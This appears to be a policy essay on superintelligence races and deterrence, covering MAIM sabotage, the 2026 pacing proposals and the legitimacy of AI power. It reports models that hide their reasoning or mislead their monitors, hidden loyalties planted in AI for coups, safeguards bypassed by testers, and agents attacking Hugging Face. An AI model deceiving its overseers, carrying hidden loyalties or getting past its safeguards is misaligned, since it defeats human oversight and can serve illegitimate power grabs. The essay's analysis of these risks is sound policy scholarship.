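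In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that China appears to lack urgency because a larger share of influential people there than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. He expects China's awareness of AI's importance to grow greatly in the next few years. If doubt is the main reason China isn't racing, its restraint could end soon after American companies show that the doubters were wrong.

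None of this rules out a secret programme, though China's shortage of advanced chips would limit its size. On balance, the public evidence suggests that China wants to keep up with the United States and is not trying to reach superintelligence first. That makes an agreement more plausible than talk of a race implies. But any agreement meant to last would still have to include a country that copies the leader and reaches superintelligence six months later.

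It is also unclear whether China would agree to hold back. In September the state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's call for slower development. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes its complaint that he wanted to exclude China from the global governance of AI. This suggests that China may still want to take part, but probably not on terms that also restrict its chips.

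### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025, weeks after Wang took out his newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War". They don't expect states to keep a voluntary pause. They argue that armies want the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger one, and that each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They expect fear of sabotage to restrain states better, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

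Suppose the United States started an AI project that could give it control over every other country. China would be in danger whether the project succeeded or the Americans lost control of the AI, so it would have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. If the United States expected this, it would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in roughly this position, whether or not they recognize it.

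They describe a series of escalating attacks. A state would begin by spying. It could then bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with a model, or have hackers quietly spoil its training. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help hide this sabotage. If the sabotage failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

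Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage. They estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it. They say that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone.

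They want governments to keep this threat of sabotage from leading to war. Each government should make clear in advance how it would respond to a dangerous project, put large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. That agreement would be modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable. They also hope the threat will persuade states to admit inspectors. An AI system might do the inspecting, reading a rival's code on site and reporting only whether the rival is building a forbidden model there.

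Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely partly on verification, as Katzke and Futerman do. The two groups differ mostly on why a state would accept it. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race are reason enough, while Hendrycks and colleagues think a state also has to fear for its data centres.

Delaney divides their prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

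- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70%);
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%);
- the United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

Together these give 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about a 25% chance that sabotage restrains the United States. The result is sensitive to his guesses, rising to 51% if each claim is 80% likely and falling to 12.5% if each is 50% likely. But even a 25% chance would matter to a government planning a race, since a six-month delay could use up nearly all of its lead.

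#### Detecting progress

For MAIM to work, China has to notice an American breakthrough in time to act on it. Delaney thinks China could probably follow events inside American companies by spying, but might still misjudge where they would lead. MAIM works best if AI improves over months to a few years, which Delaney thinks is likely. If AI improved within days, China might have no time to respond, and if it improved over many years, China could keep up and would have nothing to fear.

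#### Drawing a line

Unlike a nuclear strike, the shift from ordinary AI research to a bid for dominance isn't a single, obvious event. The best candidate for a dividing line is the point when AI starts to speed up its own development, but American companies have been moving into that stage gradually since at least the summer of 2026. A leader could continue in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

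Delaney gives two replies. The first is that vague threats can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably intrude more often if it were sure that none would. The second is that China could show where its limits were by starting with small attacks. This is hard to combine with secrecy, though. If the Americans think a spoiled training run was an accident, they will start it again. To deter them, China would have to let them know that it was responsible, and then it would have to worry about retaliation.

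#### Keeping an attack small

Bombing an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, and neither side could be sure the other would stop there. The United States might also ignore a genuine threat, because China has issued many "final warnings" without doing much. Delaney thinks most Americans would rather negotiate than risk a nuclear war, but he fears politicians might see backing down as weakness. He expects China to offer to limit its own AI as well, which would make limits easier for an American government to accept.

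MAIM also conflicts with efforts to stop theft. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security, because rivals would see less of their projects and find them harder to disrupt by hacking. Those rivals might turn to bombs sooner. But weak security lets a rival steal the model weights. A country can hardly protect its AI projects from theft while leaving them open to sabotage, so MAIM and Aschenbrenner's plan for a well-guarded American lead require opposite security policies.

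Whether MAIM is desirable depends on what one fears most. Delaney suggests that someone who considers alignment nearly impossible without a long pause might accept the risk of limited strikes to get that pause. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger would rather China never started such strikes.

### The proposals of 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Sutskever and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

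This request is modest, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. It also reflects a practical problem, since no government could enforce a limit on automated research today without a way to measure it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing measurement tools before the government gets involved. Sutskever, who now heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make things worse. None of the first twenty listed signatories works for a Chinese company.

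#### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further and asked companies to slow down. He proposed three steps, which they and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each leading company admits outside evaluators and gives them roughly the access that an employee has.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve without checks.
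3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to verify it.

The evaluators are meant to make the other promises believable. They would examine a company's finished models and how it trains them, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they could publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

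Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators open access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. But by December, Mowshowitz thought neither company had fully kept its promise, because both had intellectual property to protect and found such access expensive and annoying. An evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show can't confirm that the company has slowed down.

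The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* doubts that the evaluators would be independent. It says that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Evaluators with such ties could still do honest work, but a rival company or a foreign government would have reason to want different ones.

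In the second step, companies that agree with each other to limit what they produce may break competition law, so Amodei wants governments to help arrange the talks and grant narrow exemptions for safety. The American Conservative calls the result a cartel, in which expensive rules would protect Anthropic from newcomers. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of this objection, but a newcomer would still face them just as it became a serious competitor.

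Musk endorsed the call for pacing but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That might reduce misuse, but it wouldn't address Amodei's main concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

#### From promises to law

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing and asked Congress to make the rules compulsory. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his reason was that a single company ignoring voluntary rules could endanger the public. Under his five principles, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or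 release. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators.

The other two principles deal with speed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and that an agency could extend the wait. The agency could also stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain capability level until its safety measures caught up. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He leaves the thresholds to the agency, and much of the law's effect would depend on where it set them.

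Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait of its own, which the mathematician Olle Häggström finds absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström had compared Amodei's first plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after reading the second plan he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

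The total could be smaller than calculated, because a company could wait less often by making fewer, larger jumps between models. It could also release a series of models that each fell just short of "much more capable". An agency would have to watch for both.

Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies. A company that wanted to evade the rules could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law but revealed little. He says that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's AI law and another for its own decisions.

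#### OpenAI's limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a set of flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would agree on the limits, raise them over time, and exceed each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

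Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

e^(−(1/*N*) Σ log *q*(*x*))

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it gave the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity on some agreed text.

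This has attractions for rivals who don't trust each other, because it produces a single number that a laboratory can measure before anyone uses the model for real work. That number also tends to fall predictably as developers add computing power and data, so a company could often tell in advance that a planned training run would cross the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks it is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could still use trial and error to make its models much better at hacking or research without making them better at predicting ordinary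 text. OpenAI has reason to take this seriously, because it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Kaplan's objections are strongest against using perplexity alone. Rivals could combine it with tests of particular skills, such as hacking and AI research, although those tests would be harder to agree on. An agency would need similar tests before it could set any thresholds under Amodei's law.

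#### Checking, enforcing and staying out

Someone has to check that each party complies, and someone has to act if it doesn't. The main proposals assign these jobs differently:

| Proposal | Who checks | Who enforces | If one party stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet; it asks for the tools | Nobody yet | It offers no remedy |
| Amodei's law | Embedded evaluators and licensed auditors | American regulators | The law binds American companies anyway |
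| Amodei's global step | Somebody able to detect secret violations | The governments that sign | Export controls continue to limit its chips |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Somebody able to test unreleased models | The laboratories that agree | It can pass the limits alone |
| MAIM | Spies, and later inspectors | Rival states, by sabotage | Rivals may attack its project |

A law would largely solve the problem of an American company staying out of an agreement to hold back. OpenAI's limits would be much stronger if they were backed by law, and embedded evaluators could measure the perplexity of models that a company hasn't released. But Congress would have to pass such a law, and Trump has played down the need for one.

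US law does not bind Chinese companies. Amodei wants to slow their progress by keeping advanced chips from China and limiting its remote access to foreign data centres. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He is even more confident than Amodei about the size of that lead, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after reaching it.

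The United States could probably begin slowing down without China. While Chinese companies are behind, an American slowdown also slows them, because it gives them less to copy. But Amodei's proposed waits would add 12 to 18 months over Häggström's six generations, and most measurements put China only about half a year behind. If Chinese companies kept up their present pace, they would catch up well before the last wait ended. Unless they already had an agreement with China, American companies would then have to speed up again or accept second place.

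## Who could rightly hold such power

Somebody has to enforce an agreement to hold back, and without one, somebody may win the race. Either could leave a few people with more power than anyone has ever held. Those who want to build first for the world's sake have to show that these people may rightly hold it, and they face four moral objections:

- building superintelligence exposes people to a risk of death that they have not accepted;
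- whoever controls it dominates everyone else, which wrongs them even if the ruler is kind;
- one group's values could shape the rest of history;
- the people in charge could become corrupt, or worse people could replace them.

An answer to one objection may not answer the others. For example, a team might be incorruptible and still have no right to risk other people's lives.

### "Nothing to fight over"

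The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, accused Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. The institute expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable, and relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who it thought would be most likely to make AI friendly. Hibbard thought history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He expected companies to build AI that valued profit and governments to build AI that valued political and military power. He thought well-meaning researchers could not prevent this, because rich organisations would hire them or would buy or seize their ideas. He concluded that only a strong public movement could force governments to regulate AI in everyone's interest.

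Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He thought it was extremely hard to give a superintelligence any chosen set of values. Anyone who believed that AI simply does as it is told would fail and probably kill everyone, so people fighting over its values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He argued that a person who did know how to set an AI's values could just as well draw them fairly from the whole species, and he found it hard to believe that someone with that much understanding would choose anything as "small and mean" as profit.

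This reply makes two assumptions. The first is that fair values are no harder to build into an AI than selfish ones, but making it obey one owner looks simpler than making it represent billions of people who disagree. The second is that deep understanding of AI makes people generous, and Yudkowsky gave little evidence for that. Companies can now make models fairly obedient while understanding them poorly. He could answer that this obedience will fail in a superintelligence, and he may be right, but selfish owners could still do great harm with the AI that comes before it.

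Hibbard answered on 11 May that AI built to maximise profit might work as intended and enrich its owners at everyone else's expense. He compared AI with nuclear power, where officials inspect designs and American voters had turned against new plants. He also wanted the people who teach young AI systems to pass the kind of screening required of those who control major weapons.

Two weeks later, Hibbard answered the objection that regulation would slow honest projects and let outlaws finish first. He said that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while the government could run a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and, like the institute whose plan he criticized, hoped that the right side would be first. In his case that meant the democracies, which, being richer, might build safe AI before anyone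 else built the unsafe kind.

They also disagreed about how quickly AI would develop. Hibbard thought years or decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and superintelligence, which would give the public time to react. Yudkowsky worried that AI might improve itself too quickly for the public to react. He wrote on 29 May that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress did not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute.

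Yudkowsky had a point about the need for competence. Hibbard wanted to train AI to value human happiness as people express it in their faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough AI could satisfy this goal with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. If he was right, a law requiring Hibbard's design would have killed everyone, even if it had been passed democratically. But knowing how to build something safely doesn't give anyone the right to build it, just as an engineer who is sure that a dam will hold still needs permission to build it above a town.

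In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (May 2006) complained that an upcoming conference had no speaker in favour of regulation. The same day, he sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through governments. Anyone who thinks every powerful AI must be safe, but expects nothing from governments, has to answer this. The pivotal act that Yudkowsky later described would stop other projects without asking any government, though the people who carried it out would not have to rule anybody afterwards.

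### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to say what fair values would be. He held that the programmers of a superintelligence are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want and act on that.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes and wants the one that contains a diamond. Fred decides on box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition". The AI would make the same kind of correction for everyone. It would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had developed further together. It would act only where those predicted wishes agreed.

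Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI more cautious. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. "Muddle" is how much they contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is today. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. It should shut down safely if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict.

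The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Suppose the AI multiplies each group's share of humanity by the strength of its wishes, scored as 7 for the minority and 1 for the majority. The minority then wins by 70 to 60, though it would lose a simple head count. Somebody has to choose the method and decide whether to count infants or chimpanzees.

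Yudkowsky answered that the programmers supply only a first version. The rules could then be rewritten, or the AI replaced or switched off, if humanity was predicted to want that. He said he had found parts of his own essay obsolete within two days. He also admitted that the starting point could affect the result, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

This was his response to the fear, which he shared, that one group's values would shape the rest of history. He had told Hibbard that it would be as unfair for one civilisation to leave a permanent mark on the next billion years as for one person to do so. Most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much about the America of 2000, and people today are probably wrong about some things too.

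To test the plan, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who had the skill to build a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Neither side could usefully advise the other to convert, whether to Islam or to atheism. But each could advise the other to include everyone and to look for errors in its own present beliefs, so he resolved to follow that advice himself. This is a good argument against building one's own creed into an AI, but it works only on people who admit that their creed might be wrong. Yudkowsky also said he didn't know whether two projects this cautious would agree.

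In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that the predicted wishes would converge, since they cover many possible futures. If they didn't, the AI would shut down, and nothing would stop other people from building a different one. He also distrusted any plan that assumed history would settle into a final state. Yudkowsky's rewriting rule partly answers this because it lets the values keep changing, but only if the first version works well enough to identify when they should change.

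### Fair values without permission

Coherent Extrapolated Volition describes what a superintelligence should do for people without explaining who authorised anyone to switch it on. A similar problem would arise if a stranger predicted exactly how you would vote and cast your ballot for you. The count would be the same, but you would have lost the power to refuse, to change your mind and to hold him accountable.

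Yudkowsky accepted that, between humans, if a person has heard the argument and still disagrees, that disagreement should be final, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere. No one should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's true wishes while that person protests. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could read the person's mind needed different precautions. But human programmers would decide that their design captured what everyone wants before the AI had proved anything, so his rule for politicians should apply to them.

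In a mailing-list post from 2004, Yudkowsky suggested that if the AI worked correctly, setting it in motion would be an act of humanity's collective volition. This permission is circular, because the approval exists only if the AI works, and nobody can be sure that it works until it is running. He also considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might catch a terrible mistake, but the programmers would choose the judge.

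Hibbard's approach to politics could be combined with Yudkowsky's approach to values. A legislature or a treaty could decide whether anyone may run such a system, who inspects it and who can stop it, and leave the AI to work out what people want. This would be slow, and Yudkowsky expected politicians to get the engineering wrong, but it would give the people affected a say while they could still refuse the system.

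### Risking other people's lives

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote, when he left Anthropic, that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The low end of Hubinger's estimate is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths in a population of about eight billion. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety (Fortune, 2026), which no company can give.

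Drivers impose risks on strangers, but most of those strangers also benefit from cars, can vote on traffic laws, and can claim damages after an accident. Nobody could claim damages if AI caused human extinction. But requiring everyone's consent would let one person block any dangerous technology, including those that save lives. The practical substitute is to let institutions that answer to the people at risk decide. Governments have so far mostly allowed the risk by not forbidding it, although most Americans in the polling mentioned earlier wanted developers to wait.

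The usual reply is that somebody else will impose the risk anyway. Suppose a rival's AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and a careful company's has a 10% chance. If the company builds first and stops the rival, it halves the risk. But if both build, and their failures are independent, the chance of disaster is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

So the company has increased the total risk, unless its example makes the rival safer. To offset its own risk, it would have to reduce the rival's from 20% to about 11%. "Somebody else would do it" is therefore a good excuse only for a builder who replaces the other builder's risk or greatly reduces it.

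During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". An American government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction rejects Compton's ranking. It may do so for its own citizens if they agree, but it would also be deciding for billions of people elsewhere, many of whom might rather live under either superpower than die.

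### A kind ruler

Political philosophers in the republican tradition argue that a slave whose master never beats him is still a slave, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. They call this domination, and hold that it wrongs people even if the master never uses his power. On this view, no promise to use superintelligence kindly can remove the objection to holding such power. Katzke and Futerman fear that nothing could effectively limit the people who controlled a superintelligence, in which case the best outcome would be "enlightened despotism". They add that a country that raced in secret to protect democracy would weaken its claim to be acting for democracy. Critics of Yudkowsky's Sysop had made a similar complaint about absolute enforcement.

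Domination comes in degrees. Everyone already lives partly at the mercy of the nuclear powers. A company with a six-month lead in hacking could do a great deal of damage, but its government can regulate it, its victims can sue it and its staff can quit. The objection about domination is therefore much stronger against a plan to stop every rival than against a plan to stay slightly ahead. Its strength against the second plan depends on whether the government, victims and staff will keep those powers.

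### When nobody has to cooperate

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, he loses power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove this limit by doing their jobs, and how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might use it to take over a country.

The simplest way for one person to seize power with AI is for the AI to be openly loyal to them. Forethought imagines a crisis in which robots replace soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots follow illegal orders.

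The loyalty could also be secret. Once AI does most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell the AI to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy systems that carry it. The army might not detect the loyalty in testing, especially if the company had much better AI than the testers. Or a few people could keep the best AI abilities in hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves, which would also help them hide a loyalty or break into other people's military systems.

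Replacing many people with copies of one model also makes it less likely that anyone will refuse to join a coup. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has a 95% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A hundred copies of one model will usually decide alike, so if the model has a 95% chance of obeying, the plotter has nearly a 95% chance of getting all of them. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so the chance that all of them go along is higher than 0.6%. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some coups when other forces stayed out, so a plotter would not need to automate a whole army.

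Better alignment wouldn't prevent this, because the plotter needs AI that faithfully does what its owner wants. Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard assumed that anyone able to build such AI would choose to represent everyone, but Forethought's argument requires only one person in the right job who would not. That argument also depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in the relevant skills and, for the first two routes, on governments or armies putting that AI in important positions.

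In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also fears that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to refuse, and he wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. Forethought recommends training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no single person commands enough military AI to seize power. It also wants governments to buy from several independent suppliers. Forethought thinks these measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early, but concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of them first.

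### Who takes over from the first holder

In 2005, Hibbard doubted that a small group would keep control of its own invention. He expected that if the Singularity Institute succeeded, the American government would take over the project and threaten to imprison staff who continued the work. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The government suppressed Davida's work to protect its ability to break foreign codes.

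In June 2026, a government directive barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's account quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to comply. The blogger pastormiles, in *Who Holds the Switch*, dates this to 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, and explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. The interruption was temporary, and the company was selling a later version of Fable by November. But anyone who wants a careful company to lead also has to consider what the government with authority over it would do with the company's models.

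The armed forces had shown earlier that they could switch suppliers. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute in which the company had refused on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers would protect a government from one supplier's hidden loyalty, but it would also let the government bypass one supplier's honest refusal. For a refusal to work like a soldier's conscience, it would have to be written into law or into every supplier's contract.

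### Models that stay inside

Forethought warned in 2025 that companies would use their best models internally for months before anyone else could, with no duty to tell the public what those models could do. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the report drew on more than two dozen sources, and staff are debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. Some of the models hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

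Keeping such a model internal protects it from criminals and distillation, but fewer outsiders can see what it does. The company also still uses it, perhaps to build the next model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees. For now, the public depends on what the companies publish and what anonymous staff tell reporters.

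Anthropic's August risk report shows how much depends on a company's judgement of itself. It described an unreleased "Model 2", which was somewhat stronger than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks and which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Yet, as Axios noted, the company said on the basis of that 186-page report that it did not need to pause. Perhaps it was right, but nobody outside the company was in a good position to check.

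Outsiders do find flaws in AI models. Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute got round its safeguards within a few hours, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He wants an open research commons for frontier AI, but this would spread dangerous abilities as well as allow more scrutiny. Giving a few trusted institutes full access to unreleased models could provide much of that scrutiny while spreading those abilities less, although far fewer people would be looking for flaws.

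Companies can also withhold a single ability. Anthropic's staff used Fable 5 to automate much of their own AI research, but the company built in safeguards that stopped customers from using it for frontier AI development. It hid these safeguards from users and disclosed them only after an outcry. It said the safeguards were meant to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's advantage. Transformer observes that a company worried about safety would do much the same thing as one trying to entrench itself. It argues that people should ask who gets to decide instead of guessing at Anthropic's motives. That seems right, since even a sincere company could change hands.

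### When an emergency could justify it

A careful builder could defend a temporary monopoly much as a doctor could defend operating without consent on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. If a hostile group were about to gain permanent control of the world, and nobody else could stop it in time, a short monopoly held by someone better would leave people less dominated, so freedom would be an odd reason to forbid it. Forethought worries about coups, but would accept a single centralised project if it were necessary to reduce other risks.

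An emergency can excuse taking such power, but only as much as the emergency requires. The builder needs good evidence that a worse monopoly or a catastrophe is coming, and that a law, an agreement or better security would not prevent it. Someone other than the builder should weigh that evidence, because a person who wants power can usually find an emergency to justify taking it. The claim that America must beat China to superintelligence currently fails this test, because the public evidence that China is racing for it is weak.

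The monopoly also has to end. The Roman republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, normally for six months at most, and it ended after Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. A deadline does little to limit power if the holder can extend it. Setting an end is a serious problem for a builder who wants to stop every rival, because new rivals will keep appearing and the emergency will never be over. Such a builder could act legitimately only by handing enforcement to a body that other countries recognise. A company that wants time to repair software can meet this requirement much more easily, because the repairs eventually get done.

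Until the monopoly ends, outsiders must be able to see what the holder is doing and stop it. They should not depend on the holder for money or for the AI they use to check its models. Such oversight addresses domination as well as corruption, because people with real power to stop their ruler are no longer wholly subject to his will.

Finally, the people who bear the risk should share the gains, in a form the holder can't take back. The holder can share them without giving everyone the model. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone can use a proof once it is published, and a vaccine or a security fix can be shared in the same way. But if the company alone chooses which results to publish, everyone else's share depends on its goodwill.

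Here is how some arrangements from 2026 measure up:

| Arrangement | Necessary? | Time limit | Outside oversight | Shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners | Plausibly | Set by rivals' progress, not by a rule | Little; Anthropic chose the partners | Security repairs that reach the public |
| Fable 5's block on frontier AI research | Disputed | None announced | None beforehand | Customers keep its other uses |
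| Stronger models kept inside companies | Plausible as a reason not to release them, weaker as a reason to use them | None announced | Partial | Whatever results the company publishes |
| The government's June order | Hard to judge from outside | Brief in practice | Courts and Congress, after the fact | None evident |
| Amodei's proposed law | Regulators would judge | Waits between models, but no end date for a lead | Strong, if independent | Not its main purpose |

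Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview comes closest to holding such power rightly. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations received the model and that Anthropic's Logan Graham expected rivals to have similar ones in six to 18 months. The company was open about limiting access to gain time for a task that could be finished, and it had less time than Graham expected. But it alone decided who would be protected early. Keeping a model internal permanently is much harder to justify, because nothing obliges a company to end the arrangement.

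Companies have tried to set up some internal oversight. By 2023, Anthropic was handing control of its board to a group of experts who would gain little from its commercial success, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. This may protect the company's aims from its investors, but it doesn't make the company answer to the public, and the experts could not have stopped the June order. Outside evaluators would help more, but Mowshowitz doubts they have yet had all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

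The American government is not yet a dependable overseer either. Transformer mentions reports that the national cyber director asked CAISI, the government's own AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. In the same week, Trump defended the idea of the government taking shares in AI companies, saying it would make the public very rich. Government ownership might spread the benefits, but a government that profits from a company has a reason to oversee it less strictly. A government that owns shares in AI companies and also controls an army could itself become the kind of power holder that Forethought fears.

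Investors and executives who spoke to Axios for *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted published rules on who may use the strongest models, instead of case-by-case decisions by officials. In his June essay, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model only over hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, with protections against political favouritism. That proposal dealt mainly with the release of models, but the version he published in November also covers training and internal use, where a coup or an intelligence explosion would be more likely to begin.

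Most of the people at risk, though, live outside the United States and have no vote in its elections, so American lawmakers cannot speak for them. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. Such a body could give those people some say if it could inspect American models and stop their development, but the United States would first have to grant it that power.
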